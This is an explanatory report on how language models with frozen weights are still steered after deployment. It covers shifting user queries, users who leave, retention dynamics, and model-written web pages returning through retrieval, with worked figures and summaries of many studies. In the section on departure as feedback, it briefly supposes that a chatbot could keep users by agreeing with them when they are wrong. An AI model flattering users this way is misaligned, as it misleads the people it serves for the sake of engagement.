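# Implicit feedback to deployed AI models through queries, retrieval, memory and logs

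## How a model with fixed weights can still be steered

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train one on a very large body of writing, test it, and then deploy it for people to use. The model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, usually stay fixed during deployment. Its behaviour still changes because people ask different questions from one month to the next, search tools supply new documents, and some products save notes on earlier conversations and include them in the model's later input.

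Users can get different results from a model months after release even if the developer has kept it exactly as tested, which matters to anyone who relies on tests made before release. Part of this change traces back to the model's own earlier outputs. A user who gets a poor answer rephrases the question or goes elsewhere. Someone copies a good answer onto a web page, and the model reads that page in a later search. Researchers call such behaviour implicit feedback, because it carries information about how people received earlier outputs even though nobody pressed a rating button.

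### Weights and the full input

Weights are the numbers in a neural network that set how strongly its artificial neurons connect. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explains that training continuously adjusts them to reduce the model's errors, and that a trained model is essentially one configuration of billions of these values. California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53 (2025, AGORA archive copy), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

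"Frozen" means that the weights are no longer adjusted, so the model is a fixed function. With weights θ, it computes p_θ(y | x), the probability of each possible output y given the full input x. The full input is everything the model reads before answering: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, any memory entries and the new message. Software then draws the words from these probabilities, one fragment at a time, so two people who send the same full input can get different wording even though the probabilities are the same for both.

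A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question, even when the software always picks the most probable word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to how servers batch requests. Servers process many people's requests together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy they are. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. No content passes between users' requests this way, so this report treats the effect as noise.

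A model usually appears to remember a chat because the surrounding software sends it the whole exchange again with every message. For this reason, Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as "stateless" by default. The service even lets developers write the model's side of earlier turns, so that Claude continues from words it never produced. A beta option keeps the conversation on the server, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request. A model with no memory or retrieval therefore accumulates nothing between conversations and is the same function for every user.

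*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a paper from a company that builds memory systems, tested the model Mistral Large on four rounds of the same 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. One version could search about 700 policy documents, which never changed, and kept nothing between rounds. It solved about 6% of attempts, and its success rate stayed flat, as expected when nothing could carry over. Another version wrote itself a lesson after each task, using the correct solution if it had failed, and could look the lessons up later. It solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. The weights were identical throughout, so this improvement came entirely from text, though each version went through the four rounds only once.

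### What stays fixed and what moves

People often run together two quantities when they ask whether a model has changed. One is what the model would do on a given input, and freezing the weights fixes it. The other is what the model does in aggregate, over all the inputs that reach it in some period. For accuracy, the aggregate is

A_t = Σ q_t(x) · a(x),

where q_t(x) is the share of inputs in period t that are of kind x, and a(x) is the model's rate of correct answers on that kind. Freezing the weights does nothing to q_t.

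Suppose a model answers 95% of medical questions and 70% of coding questions correctly. If half the questions are medical and half are about coding, its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%. If the mix shifts to 20% medical and 80% coding, overall accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. The 7.5-point drop is the 25-point accuracy gap between the two subjects multiplied by the 30% of traffic that shifted. The model's weights are the same, and it answers any given question as well as it did before.

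Someone who watches only overall accuracy will conclude that the model has deteriorated, and may look for a fault that does not exist. A shift towards medical questions would likewise raise overall accuracy without any improvement in the model. Breaking the figures down by subject removes this confusion only partly, because the 95% accuracy on medical questions is itself an average. If people asking about colds leave and people asking about rare diseases stay, medical accuracy drops too. Freezing the weights fixes only how the model responds to a given full input, so any accuracy figure averaged over many inputs also depends on who asks what.

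*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in which inputs arrive, P(x), from concept shift, a change in the right answer to a given input, P(y | x). In machine learning, the move from 50/50 to 20/80 is called a covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives as examples of concept shift the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which doctors revise, and names for soft drinks, which differ across the United States. For language models, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that people adopt as slang for something good.

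The two shifts can produce the same overall accuracy. Keep the mix at 50/50, and suppose the model gives the same answers as before, but new clinical guidelines make 15 of every 100 medical answers wrong. Medical accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and the total again falls to 75%. Correcting those answers requires giving the model the new guidelines, either in its input or through retraining. More medical traffic would not correct them.

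### When a change counts as feedback

Either kind of shift can be unrelated to the model's own behavior. For the model's behavior to contribute, there must be a feedback channel, a route by which a model's earlier outputs change what it or its successor later reads or trains on. A feedback channel requires three conditions.

1. Earlier outputs changed something in the world, such as a person's habits, a web page or a stored file.
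2. That change reaches a later input or a later training set.
3. The model, or its successor, behaves differently as a result.

Ordinary drift does not meet the first condition. Homework questions arrive when a school term starts, and people ask about a new government when the old one falls. Both would have happened even if the model had been switched off for the previous month. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" covers only the changes that a system's behaviour causes.

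*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which speech recognition products work worse for non-native speakers, and some of those speakers stop using them. The outputs have changed who uses the product, so the recordings it receives now come mostly from native speakers. If the developer retrains on those recordings, the product becomes even worse for the people who left. Even before any retraining, average accuracy rises because the hardest cases have gone, and a company could easily take this as a sign that the product has improved.

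A change can also meet only the first condition. If someone follows a model's advice on a tax form, never comes back and writes nothing about it, the output has affected the world, but that effect never reaches the model. Likewise, a company may archive every conversation and train on none of them.

Retraining is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feedback loop. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as one in which training or validation data depend on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions. This definition is too narrow for language models because it leaves out feedback that returns through the input. Pagan and colleagues point out that if the new data would have arrived whatever the system decided, retraining on it does not create a model feedback loop, even if the weights change a lot.

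Self-caused change can take the form of either shift. The departing speakers are a covariate shift. For concept shift, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation app that predicts the fastest way home from a concert. Enough drivers follow the prediction to clog the road, and the right answer is now a different road. (Their survey writes the data that arise after deployment as a function of the deployed model's parameters, D(θ), the distribution map.)

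In practice, the first condition is the hard one to check because it depends on what would have happened without the model's outputs. Suppose coding questions jump in September, when term begins. The new term may explain the jump, but students may also have discovered that the model does their assignments well and told their friends. A log of questions shows the jump but not its cause. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison with people the model's earlier answers did not reach.

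### Four routes back to the model

A deployed language model has four main routes by which its outputs can return.

| Route | What carries the signal | How fast it acts | Must weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Users' choices to return or leave, what they ask, how they word it | Seconds within one conversation; days to months across all users | No |
| Retrieval corpus | Documents that contain the model's text or respond to it | Once someone publishes the document and the search index picks it up | No |
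| Persistent memory | Text stored from earlier sessions | From the next session | No |
| Logged interactions | Stored conversations and user actions | At the next training run | Yes, in the successor |

Queries can steer even a model that stores nothing, because its users remember its earlier answers. They come back with a more precise question, or they learn that asking isn't worthwhile and stop.

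This route is fastest within a single conversation, where a complaint about the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such a complaint helps a frozen model. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the error 86.3% of the time without the comment and 95.6% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, went from 42.7% to 77.9%. Feedback from real conversations produced similar gains, from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, but these figures are less reliable because the separate model that judged whether each problem was solved agreed only weakly with a human check on those conversations.

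Logged interactions instead influence the deployed model's replacement, while the deployed model itself stays frozen. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) quantifies this effect in an idealised case. Let Q_t be the distribution of next words, in each context, in the data collected for retraining after round t. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, standard training yields a new model whose predictions are P_{t+1} = Q_t. The new model therefore matches the distribution of its training data, including whatever share the old model wrote. Real training only approximates this.

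A user can also move a conversation from the first route to the second by posting it online. If a developer later collects that page for training, the conversation can affect the weights through a path that no company log records.

### Ratings and behaviour

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on request, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. It is easy to interpret but scarce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that 1–3% of users are willing to give it, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

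Implicit feedback is anything people's behaviour reveals without a rating. Search engines and recommender systems have relied on it for decades, mostly in the form of clicks. Chatbots offer few links to click, so researchers look first at what users type next. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort these replies into repeating or rephrasing the request, correcting the model, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. Even a blunt reply such as "no, that's wrong" counts as implicit in this usage because it is part of the conversation.

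Wang and colleagues report signs of user dissatisfaction in about 12% of 88,920 real ChatGPT conversations, and signs of satisfaction in 5%. They also cite an earlier count by Don-Yehiya's group, which found feedback in about 30% of conversations. The difference is probably due more to the methods of detection than to the users. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the conversations, with criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings, so their measure of implicit feedback relies on explicit feedback. More than four in five conversations had neither label, and the users in those may have been content or may have given up.

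Mouse and eye movements can also help predict which answers people prefer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A program given only the text correctly predicted a worker's preference between two answers 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. Mouse movement accounted for most of the improvement, partly because people have to scroll to finish a long answer and tend to finish the ones they like.

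Implicit feedback is harder to interpret than a rating. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The follow-up looks like a correction, but the first recipe may have been good. When the researchers used a model to sort real complaints and corrections, it classified only 47.9% as offering a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question.

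Implicit feedback can also steer a model without anyone collecting it. When a user leaves without comment, the model stops receiving their questions, which changes the mix of inputs even if no one measures it. Mouse movements, by contrast, have no effect unless the company logs them.

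## How the queries change: who asks, what they ask and how they phrase it

A model's answers affect the queries it later receives, because people who read the answers form a view of what the model is good for and act on that view the next time they have a question.

### What users do after an answer

| What the user does | What reaches the model | What it suggests about the earlier answer | Another explanation |
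|---|---|---|---|
| Follows up | A question that builds on the answer | It was good enough to use | It was incomplete |
| Rephrases | The same request in other words | It missed the point | The user now wants something else |
| Reuses a prompt | Old wording with new content | That wording worked | Habit |
| Brings a harder task | A longer or more specialised request | Easier tasks went well | The user's work became harder |
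| Tells others | Requests from new people | Someone found it worth sharing | Advertising brought them |
| Leaves | Nothing | It was not worth the effort | The user's project ended |

Follow-ups and rephrasings usually arrive in the same conversation, so the model reads them next to the answer that prompted them. A company can also keep them as training data. A harder task or a reused prompt usually arrives in a new conversation, and nothing in the input connects it to an earlier answer. The company can connect the two if its records identify the same person in both conversations, but it will rarely know that a new user came on a friend's advice. Departures are even harder to detect, because they produce no query and show up only in a count of who came back.

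### New users or changed users

The query distribution, the mix of requests a model receives, can change in two ways. A composition effect is a change that occurs because different people are asking. An adaptation effect is a change that occurs because the same people ask differently. To write this down, divide the users into groups g. Let s_t(g) be the share of queries in period t that come from group g, and q_t(x | g) the share of that group's queries that are of kind x. Then

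q_t(x) = Σ s_t(g) · q_t(x | g).

Composition effects change s_t(g), and adaptation effects change q_t(x | g).

Suppose 10% of existing users' queries are about coding. New users then arrive and soon send a third of all queries, and 40% of theirs are about coding. The overall share rises to 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 40% = 20%, although no existing user has changed. The share would also reach 20% if no new users came and existing users doubled their share of coding queries.

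Even when we know which effect occurred, we may not know whether the model caused it. New users may arrive on a friend's advice or for their own reasons. A user may write longer prompts because the model handles them well or because they have a new job.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated the two effects for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, over six months of 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to measure the whole population. They also followed 11,905 individual users and counted anyone who had not appeared in the previous three months as new. Heavy users are rare, so they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from 1 to 50 or more.

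Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Sentences became about one and a half times as long. Individual users changed much less, with their sentences growing only 6–10% over their time on the service. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that, compared with the changes within users, the population trends were about three times as large and the differences between light and heavy users about ten times as large. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks from early on, so they had not learned to do this through long use.

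Copilot use shifted toward harder work mostly because new users arrived, not because existing users learned to use it differently. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who were active on only one to four days, grouped them by start date, and found that those who joined later already behaved in the newer way. Conversations grew longer across the service even though they grew shorter over time among moderately active users. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), which follows a year of requests to language models, likewise finds that later groups of users typically send longer inputs and differ more from one another.

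Neither study shows why the newcomers came. They may have heard that the chatbot wrote good letters, in which case its earlier outputs helped to bring them, or they may have come only because Microsoft promoted it. Hicke and Tomlinson also acknowledge that the Copilot averages could hide individuals who changed a lot in opposite directions.

### Early habits, and the trouble with WildChat

Few researchers outside the AI companies can see records like Copilot's. Many use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 sessions. The researchers split each session's opening message into the task and the wording around it, such as "can you help me", and measured how far each part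 differed from the user's earlier messages.

Users kept bringing new tasks, but on average they settled on two to four kinds of wording within about five sessions. The curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted imply that by the twentieth session a regular user has brought roughly 14 kinds of task and used three or four kinds of wording. Different users settled on different wordings, so there was no sign that they converge on one best style.

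Users tended to keep the phrasing they started with. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, against 2.5% for other users. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early sessions shape later ones, but habit would produce the same figures, since someone who is polite to everyone will say "please" both early and late. Their regression gives each user a separate baseline, but whether someone said "please" early is a fixed fact about that person, so the regression cannot distinguish the influence of early sessions from an existing habit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot support causal claims.

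Data on 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggest, but do not show, that a model influences how its users phrase their queries. Before the move, their wording had almost stopped varying. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from that wording about as much as a beginner's early messages differ from one another. The new model may have prompted them to experiment again. But they chose whether and when to move, and a new kind of work could have led to both the move and the new wording.

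If users do settle within five sessions, this may partly explain why Copilot's users seemed to change so little. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter. A heavy user would have finished adapting well before the first quarter ended, so the comparison would miss most of the change.

WildChat is also a poor guide to ordinary users. Hicke and Tomlinson ran their analysis on a later version with 4.8 million conversations and found that its users most resembled Copilot's heaviest ones. Even its occasional users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming, compared with 5.1% for occasional Copilot users, and 21.6% to creative writing, compared with 3.5%. Over time, requests to gather information for a task rose on Copilot but fell by half in WildChat.

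Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the later version of WildChat consists of messages built from templates rather than ordinary conversation. They counted a message as templated if at least 100 conversations begin with the same 500 characters. One template, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, accounts for 145,547 conversations. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled IP address, so a household or an office can look like one person.

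A script that sends the same template every day looks like a user with fixed habits, so scripts may have made Zhu and colleagues' users seem more settled than they were. The effect is probably small, because nine of the ten most common templates surged only after the study period. Copilot's users also changed little, and Microsoft's records do not rely on IP addresses to identify them.

### Requests that leave more unsaid

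Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action ("translate", "summarise") fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. More people pasted in text with no instruction, or wrote a fragment such as "to English" instead of "translate this to English". The share of requests with "please" or another mark of politeness fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

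Longer conversations could explain part of the fall in the share of task prompts that name the action, since a follow-up message can rely on what came before. Šekrst and Karlić report separate figures for opening messages and follow-ups. If the 2025 sample had the same mix of the two as the 2023 sample, 48.9% of its task prompts would name the action instead of 48.0%. The larger share of follow-ups therefore explains about one percentage point of the 14.9-point fall.

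No such correction is possible for users, because the samples do not track the same people. Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much a chatbot can infer, which would be an adaptation caused by the models. But they also say that ChatGPT's much larger user base in 2025 could have produced the same figures. In a small preliminary sample linked to a forum about prompting techniques, they found the opposite trend, towards more explicit requests. The direction of change seems to depend heavily on whose prompts a researcher collects.

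### An experiment that shows the model's influence

To show that a model changed its users' queries, researchers need to give similar people different models. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to the image generator DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with software that silently rewrote their prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had. Each person made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, and those in the top fifth earned a bonus. The generators kept nothing between attempts, so only the participants could learn from earlier ones.

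People randomly assigned to use DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people assigned to DALL-E 2, and the gap widened over successive attempts. The DALL-E 3 users also reused more of their previous prompts. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the models caused these differences in the prompts.

Jahani and colleagues then used replay, running stored prompts through the other model, to find out how much the changed prompts mattered. Write Q(model, prompts) for the average similarity between the resulting images and the target. The improvement from the old model to the new one splits into two parts:

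Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)].

The better model added 0.0084 when the prompts stayed the same, and the changed prompts added 0.0079, so each accounts for about half of the total improvement. The new prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which suggests that people had adapted to what DALL-E 3 could do and had not simply become better at writing prompts. The silent rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the improvement, often because it added details that the user did not want.

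This is good evidence that a model can change how people ask within half an hour. It is weaker evidence about daily chatbot use, because the participants had a clear target and a reason to keep trying, while most people stop at an answer that is good enough. The total improvement was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### What shifted queries do to a model

A change in the queries matters more if the model handles the new ones badly. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this in 192 settings built from WildChat. In each setting, the training prompts came from a different period, group of users or place than the test prompts. They fine-tuned each of three small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on 27 different sets of prompts and answers, which gave 81 models.

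Each test compares a model trained on mismatched prompts with one trained on prompts from the same source as the test. Both models answer the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picks the better answer or marks a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model loses. In one case, a model trained on prompts from the earliest months lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from several months later, tied 15% and won about 30%.

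The average loss rate was 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance. This does not mean that the models became 73% worse, because a model that loses every comparison by a tiny margin has a loss rate of 100%. The figure also does not compare a model with its own earlier results, so it cannot show that a frozen model has declined since release.

The average also hides a wide split:

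| Training and test prompts differ by | Settings | Lost | Won | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The MAUVE similarity score is near 1 when two sets of prompts are alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high across user groups. So the measured distance between the prompts cannot explain the difference in loss rates.

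The design of the comparisons probably explains some of this difference. In the time settings, the matched model trained on every month up to and including the test month, so the two models learned from many of the same months. In the other settings, they learned from separate groups or places. The 44% is the more relevant figure for a company that wants to know how its model will perform next year as its users change, and in that comparison the mismatched model came fairly close to doing as well as the matched one.

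Model size made no clear difference within the range tested, but models of 7 to 14 billion weights may not represent much larger ones trained on more varied data. GPT-4o's preferences are also only a stand-in for users' preferences, and these contests measure the effects of a shift without showing what caused it. Seegmiller and Preum's printed example of change over time is the Midjourney template, which could reflect a few busy users as easily as a change in how people write.

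### Departure as feedback

Differences in how many users leave each month compound. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 users each, and each month 95% of the first group stay but only 80% of the second. After six months, about 735 of the first group remain (1,000 × 0.95⁶) and about 262 of the second (1,000 × 0.80⁶). The second group has gone from half of all users to about a quarter.

If the model answers 90% of the first group's questions correctly and 60% of the second's, and everyone asks equally often, overall accuracy rises from 75% to 82% even though the company has lost most of the people it served badly. Accuracy rose in the same way for the speech recognition products that non-native speakers stopped using.

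New arrivals slow the decline but may not reverse it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the size n of a group as

n_{t+1} = n_t · ν(R) + b,

where R is the group's average loss (how badly the model serves it), ν(R) is the fraction who stay, which falls as R rises, and b is the number of newcomers. If 50 people join each group every month in the example above, the first group stays at 1,000. The second settles at 50 / (1 − 0.80) = 250. Equal recruitment still leaves it a quarter of the size of the other.

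If the model's weights are frozen, the damage stops there, but retraining on the users who remain can make it worse. Hashimoto and colleagues give a simple example with two groups, one whose correct answer is −1 and one whose correct answer is +1. The model must give everyone the same number. When the groups are the same size, the best compromise is 0. If one group becomes slightly larger, retraining moves the number towards its answer, more of its members stay, and the next retraining moves the number further. They prove that any small imbalance grows in this way when the fraction of each group that stays is e^(−R), where R is the group's squared error.

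Hashimoto and colleagues also tested whether a model's quality affects people's willingness to stay. Paid workers retyped tweets using one of ten autocomplete systems and then said whether they would keep using it, giving 1,000 responses. For tweets in African-American English, a training method that gives extra weight to the worst-served cases raised the share willing to continue from about 70% to 85%. Because the test compared people given different systems, it is better evidence of cause than a record of who left. But it measured only a stated intention, and the researchers simulated the later rounds.

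Staying is a sign that users are satisfied, but satisfied users are not always well served. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that people may stay with a speaker-verification system because it recognises them, but with a lender because it approves their loans. An applicant may leave a lender that was right to refuse the loan. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could keep users by agreeing with them when they are wrong.

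The reasons for staying can also lie entirely with the user. Zhu and colleagues found that people whose first few messages varied more in wording kept using the service for longer. But someone with many uses for a chatbot would probably both vary their wording and stay, whatever the company did, so the finding doesn't show that encouraging new users to experiment would make them stay longer.

Most people who leave one chatbot can go to another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups of users that divide their time among several services. In one version, each group multiplies the share of time it gives a service by e^(−γR), where R is its average loss there and γ sets how strongly it reacts. It then rescales the shares to add up to one. Suppose a group's losses are 0.1 on one service and 0.3 on another,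 with γ = 5. The ratio of the better service's share to the other's grows by a factor of e^(5 × 0.2), about 2.7, each round. Starting from an even split, the group spends 95% of its time on the better service after three rounds, even if neither service retrains.

Dean and colleagues prove that when services do retrain on the users they have, the stable outcomes are segmented, with each group using a single service. In their example, one language model is good at creative writing and another at homework, and each receives more and more of the prompts it already handles well. This can leave people better off than a single service would, since a group that is poorly served by one service can find another that suits it. The theorem assumes idealised users who notice which service is better and move towards it, and Copilot users who act out of habit may not be so attentive.

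*State of AI* (2026) examines traffic through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models. It reports that some groups of early users stayed with the model that first suited their work, even after newer ones appeared. They may have stayed because its answers were good or because rebuilding working software around a different model would take effort, and traffic records alone are not enough to separate the two reasons.

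## How a model's own writing returns through the documents it retrieves

A frozen model has no information about events after its training data ends, so many chatbots can also search the web. The pages they find become part of the model's full input. A growing share of those pages contains text that a language model wrote, and some repeat the same chatbot's earlier output.

### From a question to a cited answer

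Researchers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually works like this:

1. A user asks a question, and the software turns it into one or more search queries.
2. A search system looks through the retrieval corpus, the collection of documents it can search, and picks out candidates.
3. A ranker orders the candidates by how relevant they seem, and the system keeps the top few.
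4. The software pastes those documents, or excerpts from them, into the model's input next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer from this input.
6. The answer cites some of the documents, usually as numbered links.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, write the whole process as

s = G(p, q, R(q, D), K).

Here R is the retrieval step, which takes the question q and the corpus D and returns a few documents. G is the generation step, which produces the answer s from those documents, the question, a prompt p and the knowledge K in the model's weights. Freezing the weights fixes K but not D, which changes whenever someone publishes a page.

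A model's own writing returns through retrieval only if someone publishes an answer, perhaps after editing it, a search engine indexes the page, and a ranker places it near the top for some later question. The software then inserts the text into the input, where the model may use and cite it. Most answers probably never leave a private chat, and a published answer that ranks four-hundredth has no effect on the model through this channel.

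Many people now get answers this way. Google says more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that they appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. About 30% of the sites they cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so a page's visible Google ranking is only a rough guide to whether a model will read it.

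### How much model-written text is already there

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' error rates. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the weakest links from the rest of the web, which include many small businesses, and 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

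According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite found that the share of new articles that are mainly AI-generated has held near 50% for more than a year. Because old pages stay online, the share across the whole web can keep rising towards the share among new pages long after that share has levelled off.

Much of this text reaches search results. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and classified 13.6% of the sites it could analyse as mostly machine-written. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results.

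Chatbots also cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited pages they could read, their detector labelled 16% as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3%. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

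Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, report a much larger share for ChatGPT, at 38.9% of cited pages in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Most of their questions ask for comparisons of products, businesses or places, and marketers most want to influence those answers. On more general questions, the shares were 20.6% and 27.5%. Druck and Smith also counted pages that their detector labelled as a mix of human and AI writing, while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out the doubtful cases.

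These figures only set an upper limit on feedback. A detector estimates whether a machine wrote a page, but it doesn't show which model wrote it or whether the page repeats an answer to the current question.

### Whether rankers prefer model-written text

If rankers treated all text alike, model-written pages would appear in search results about as often as they appear among the relevant pages. Several studies have tested this on dense retrievers, which convert the question q and each document d into lists of numbers, h(q) and h(d), and score the match as

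score(q, d) = h(q) · h(d).

Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrieval systems tend to rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though the two mean the same thing. They called this source bias.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result and then examined the retrievers at an earlier stage of training. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever initially ranked the correct human passage first for 27.7% of queries and the correct model-written one first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions with passages marked as relevant, the figures were 24.0% for human passages and 31.0% for model-written ones. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text on one dataset and model-written text on another.

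Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text on each of the 14 datasets, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable. The other eight gave mixed results. When the researchers trained three of them on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards model-written text.

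Huang and colleagues attribute the shift to a shortcut in the training data. Passages marked as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than other passages, and so does text from language models. A retriever that learns to score the style of relevant passages highly will therefore also score model-written passages highly. Both studies support the view that training creates the preference, but predictable wording may be only a small part of the reason. In Huang and colleagues' data, the correlation between predictable wording and retrieval scores was very weak (between −0.02 and −0.03), and Xion and Nejdl found that a measure of predictability built from the retriever itself matched relevance barely better than chance.

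Evidence from a real search engine suggests the opposite. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined Google results from June 2025 and found that AI-generated articles made up 14% of the articles that ranked but only 7% of those in first place. The laboratory tests compare only two versions of the same passage, whereas a search engine's ranking can also depend on who links to a site. AI text is most common on poorly connected sites, so it may rank low because of where it appears.

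A chatbot may cite a page even if it ranks low in search results. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not in the search results the researchers had retrieved.

### What happens as model-written pages accumulate

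Chen and colleagues ran an early simulation of the full loop in 2024. They started with a human-written corpus and 200 questions from each of four datasets. Five language models answered the questions from memory, and the researchers added the answers to the corpus. In each later round, the models answered again using retrieved documents, and the researchers added those answers too.

Adding model-written text to the searched documents improved retrieval at first. With BM25, a standard ranker that matches words, the share of trivia questions with a correct answer in the top five documents rose from 62.5% to 82%. Over the following rounds, this measure fell for most rankers, by about a fifth on average on two of the datasets. By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, yet the models answered about as many questions correctly as before.

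The simulation probably exaggerates how fast human text would disappear, because five models each added an answer in every round and no people added new text. By the end, the corpus would have held about 50 model-written texts for each question, enough to fill the top 50.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured the takeover stage by stage. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 new pages per question, each combining several of the original ten in the style of a site that wants search traffic. The researchers added one of these pages in each of 20 rounds and tracked three measures:

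- Pool contamination is the AI-generated share of all the pages available for a question. After r rounds it is r / (10 + r), which gives 50% after ten rounds and 67% after twenty.
- Exposure contamination is the AI-generated share of the top ten results.
- Citation contamination is the AI-generated share of the pages that the answer cites.

They used two rankers, BM25 and a language model that reorders the results. Each cell below gives BM25 first and the language model second.

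| AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

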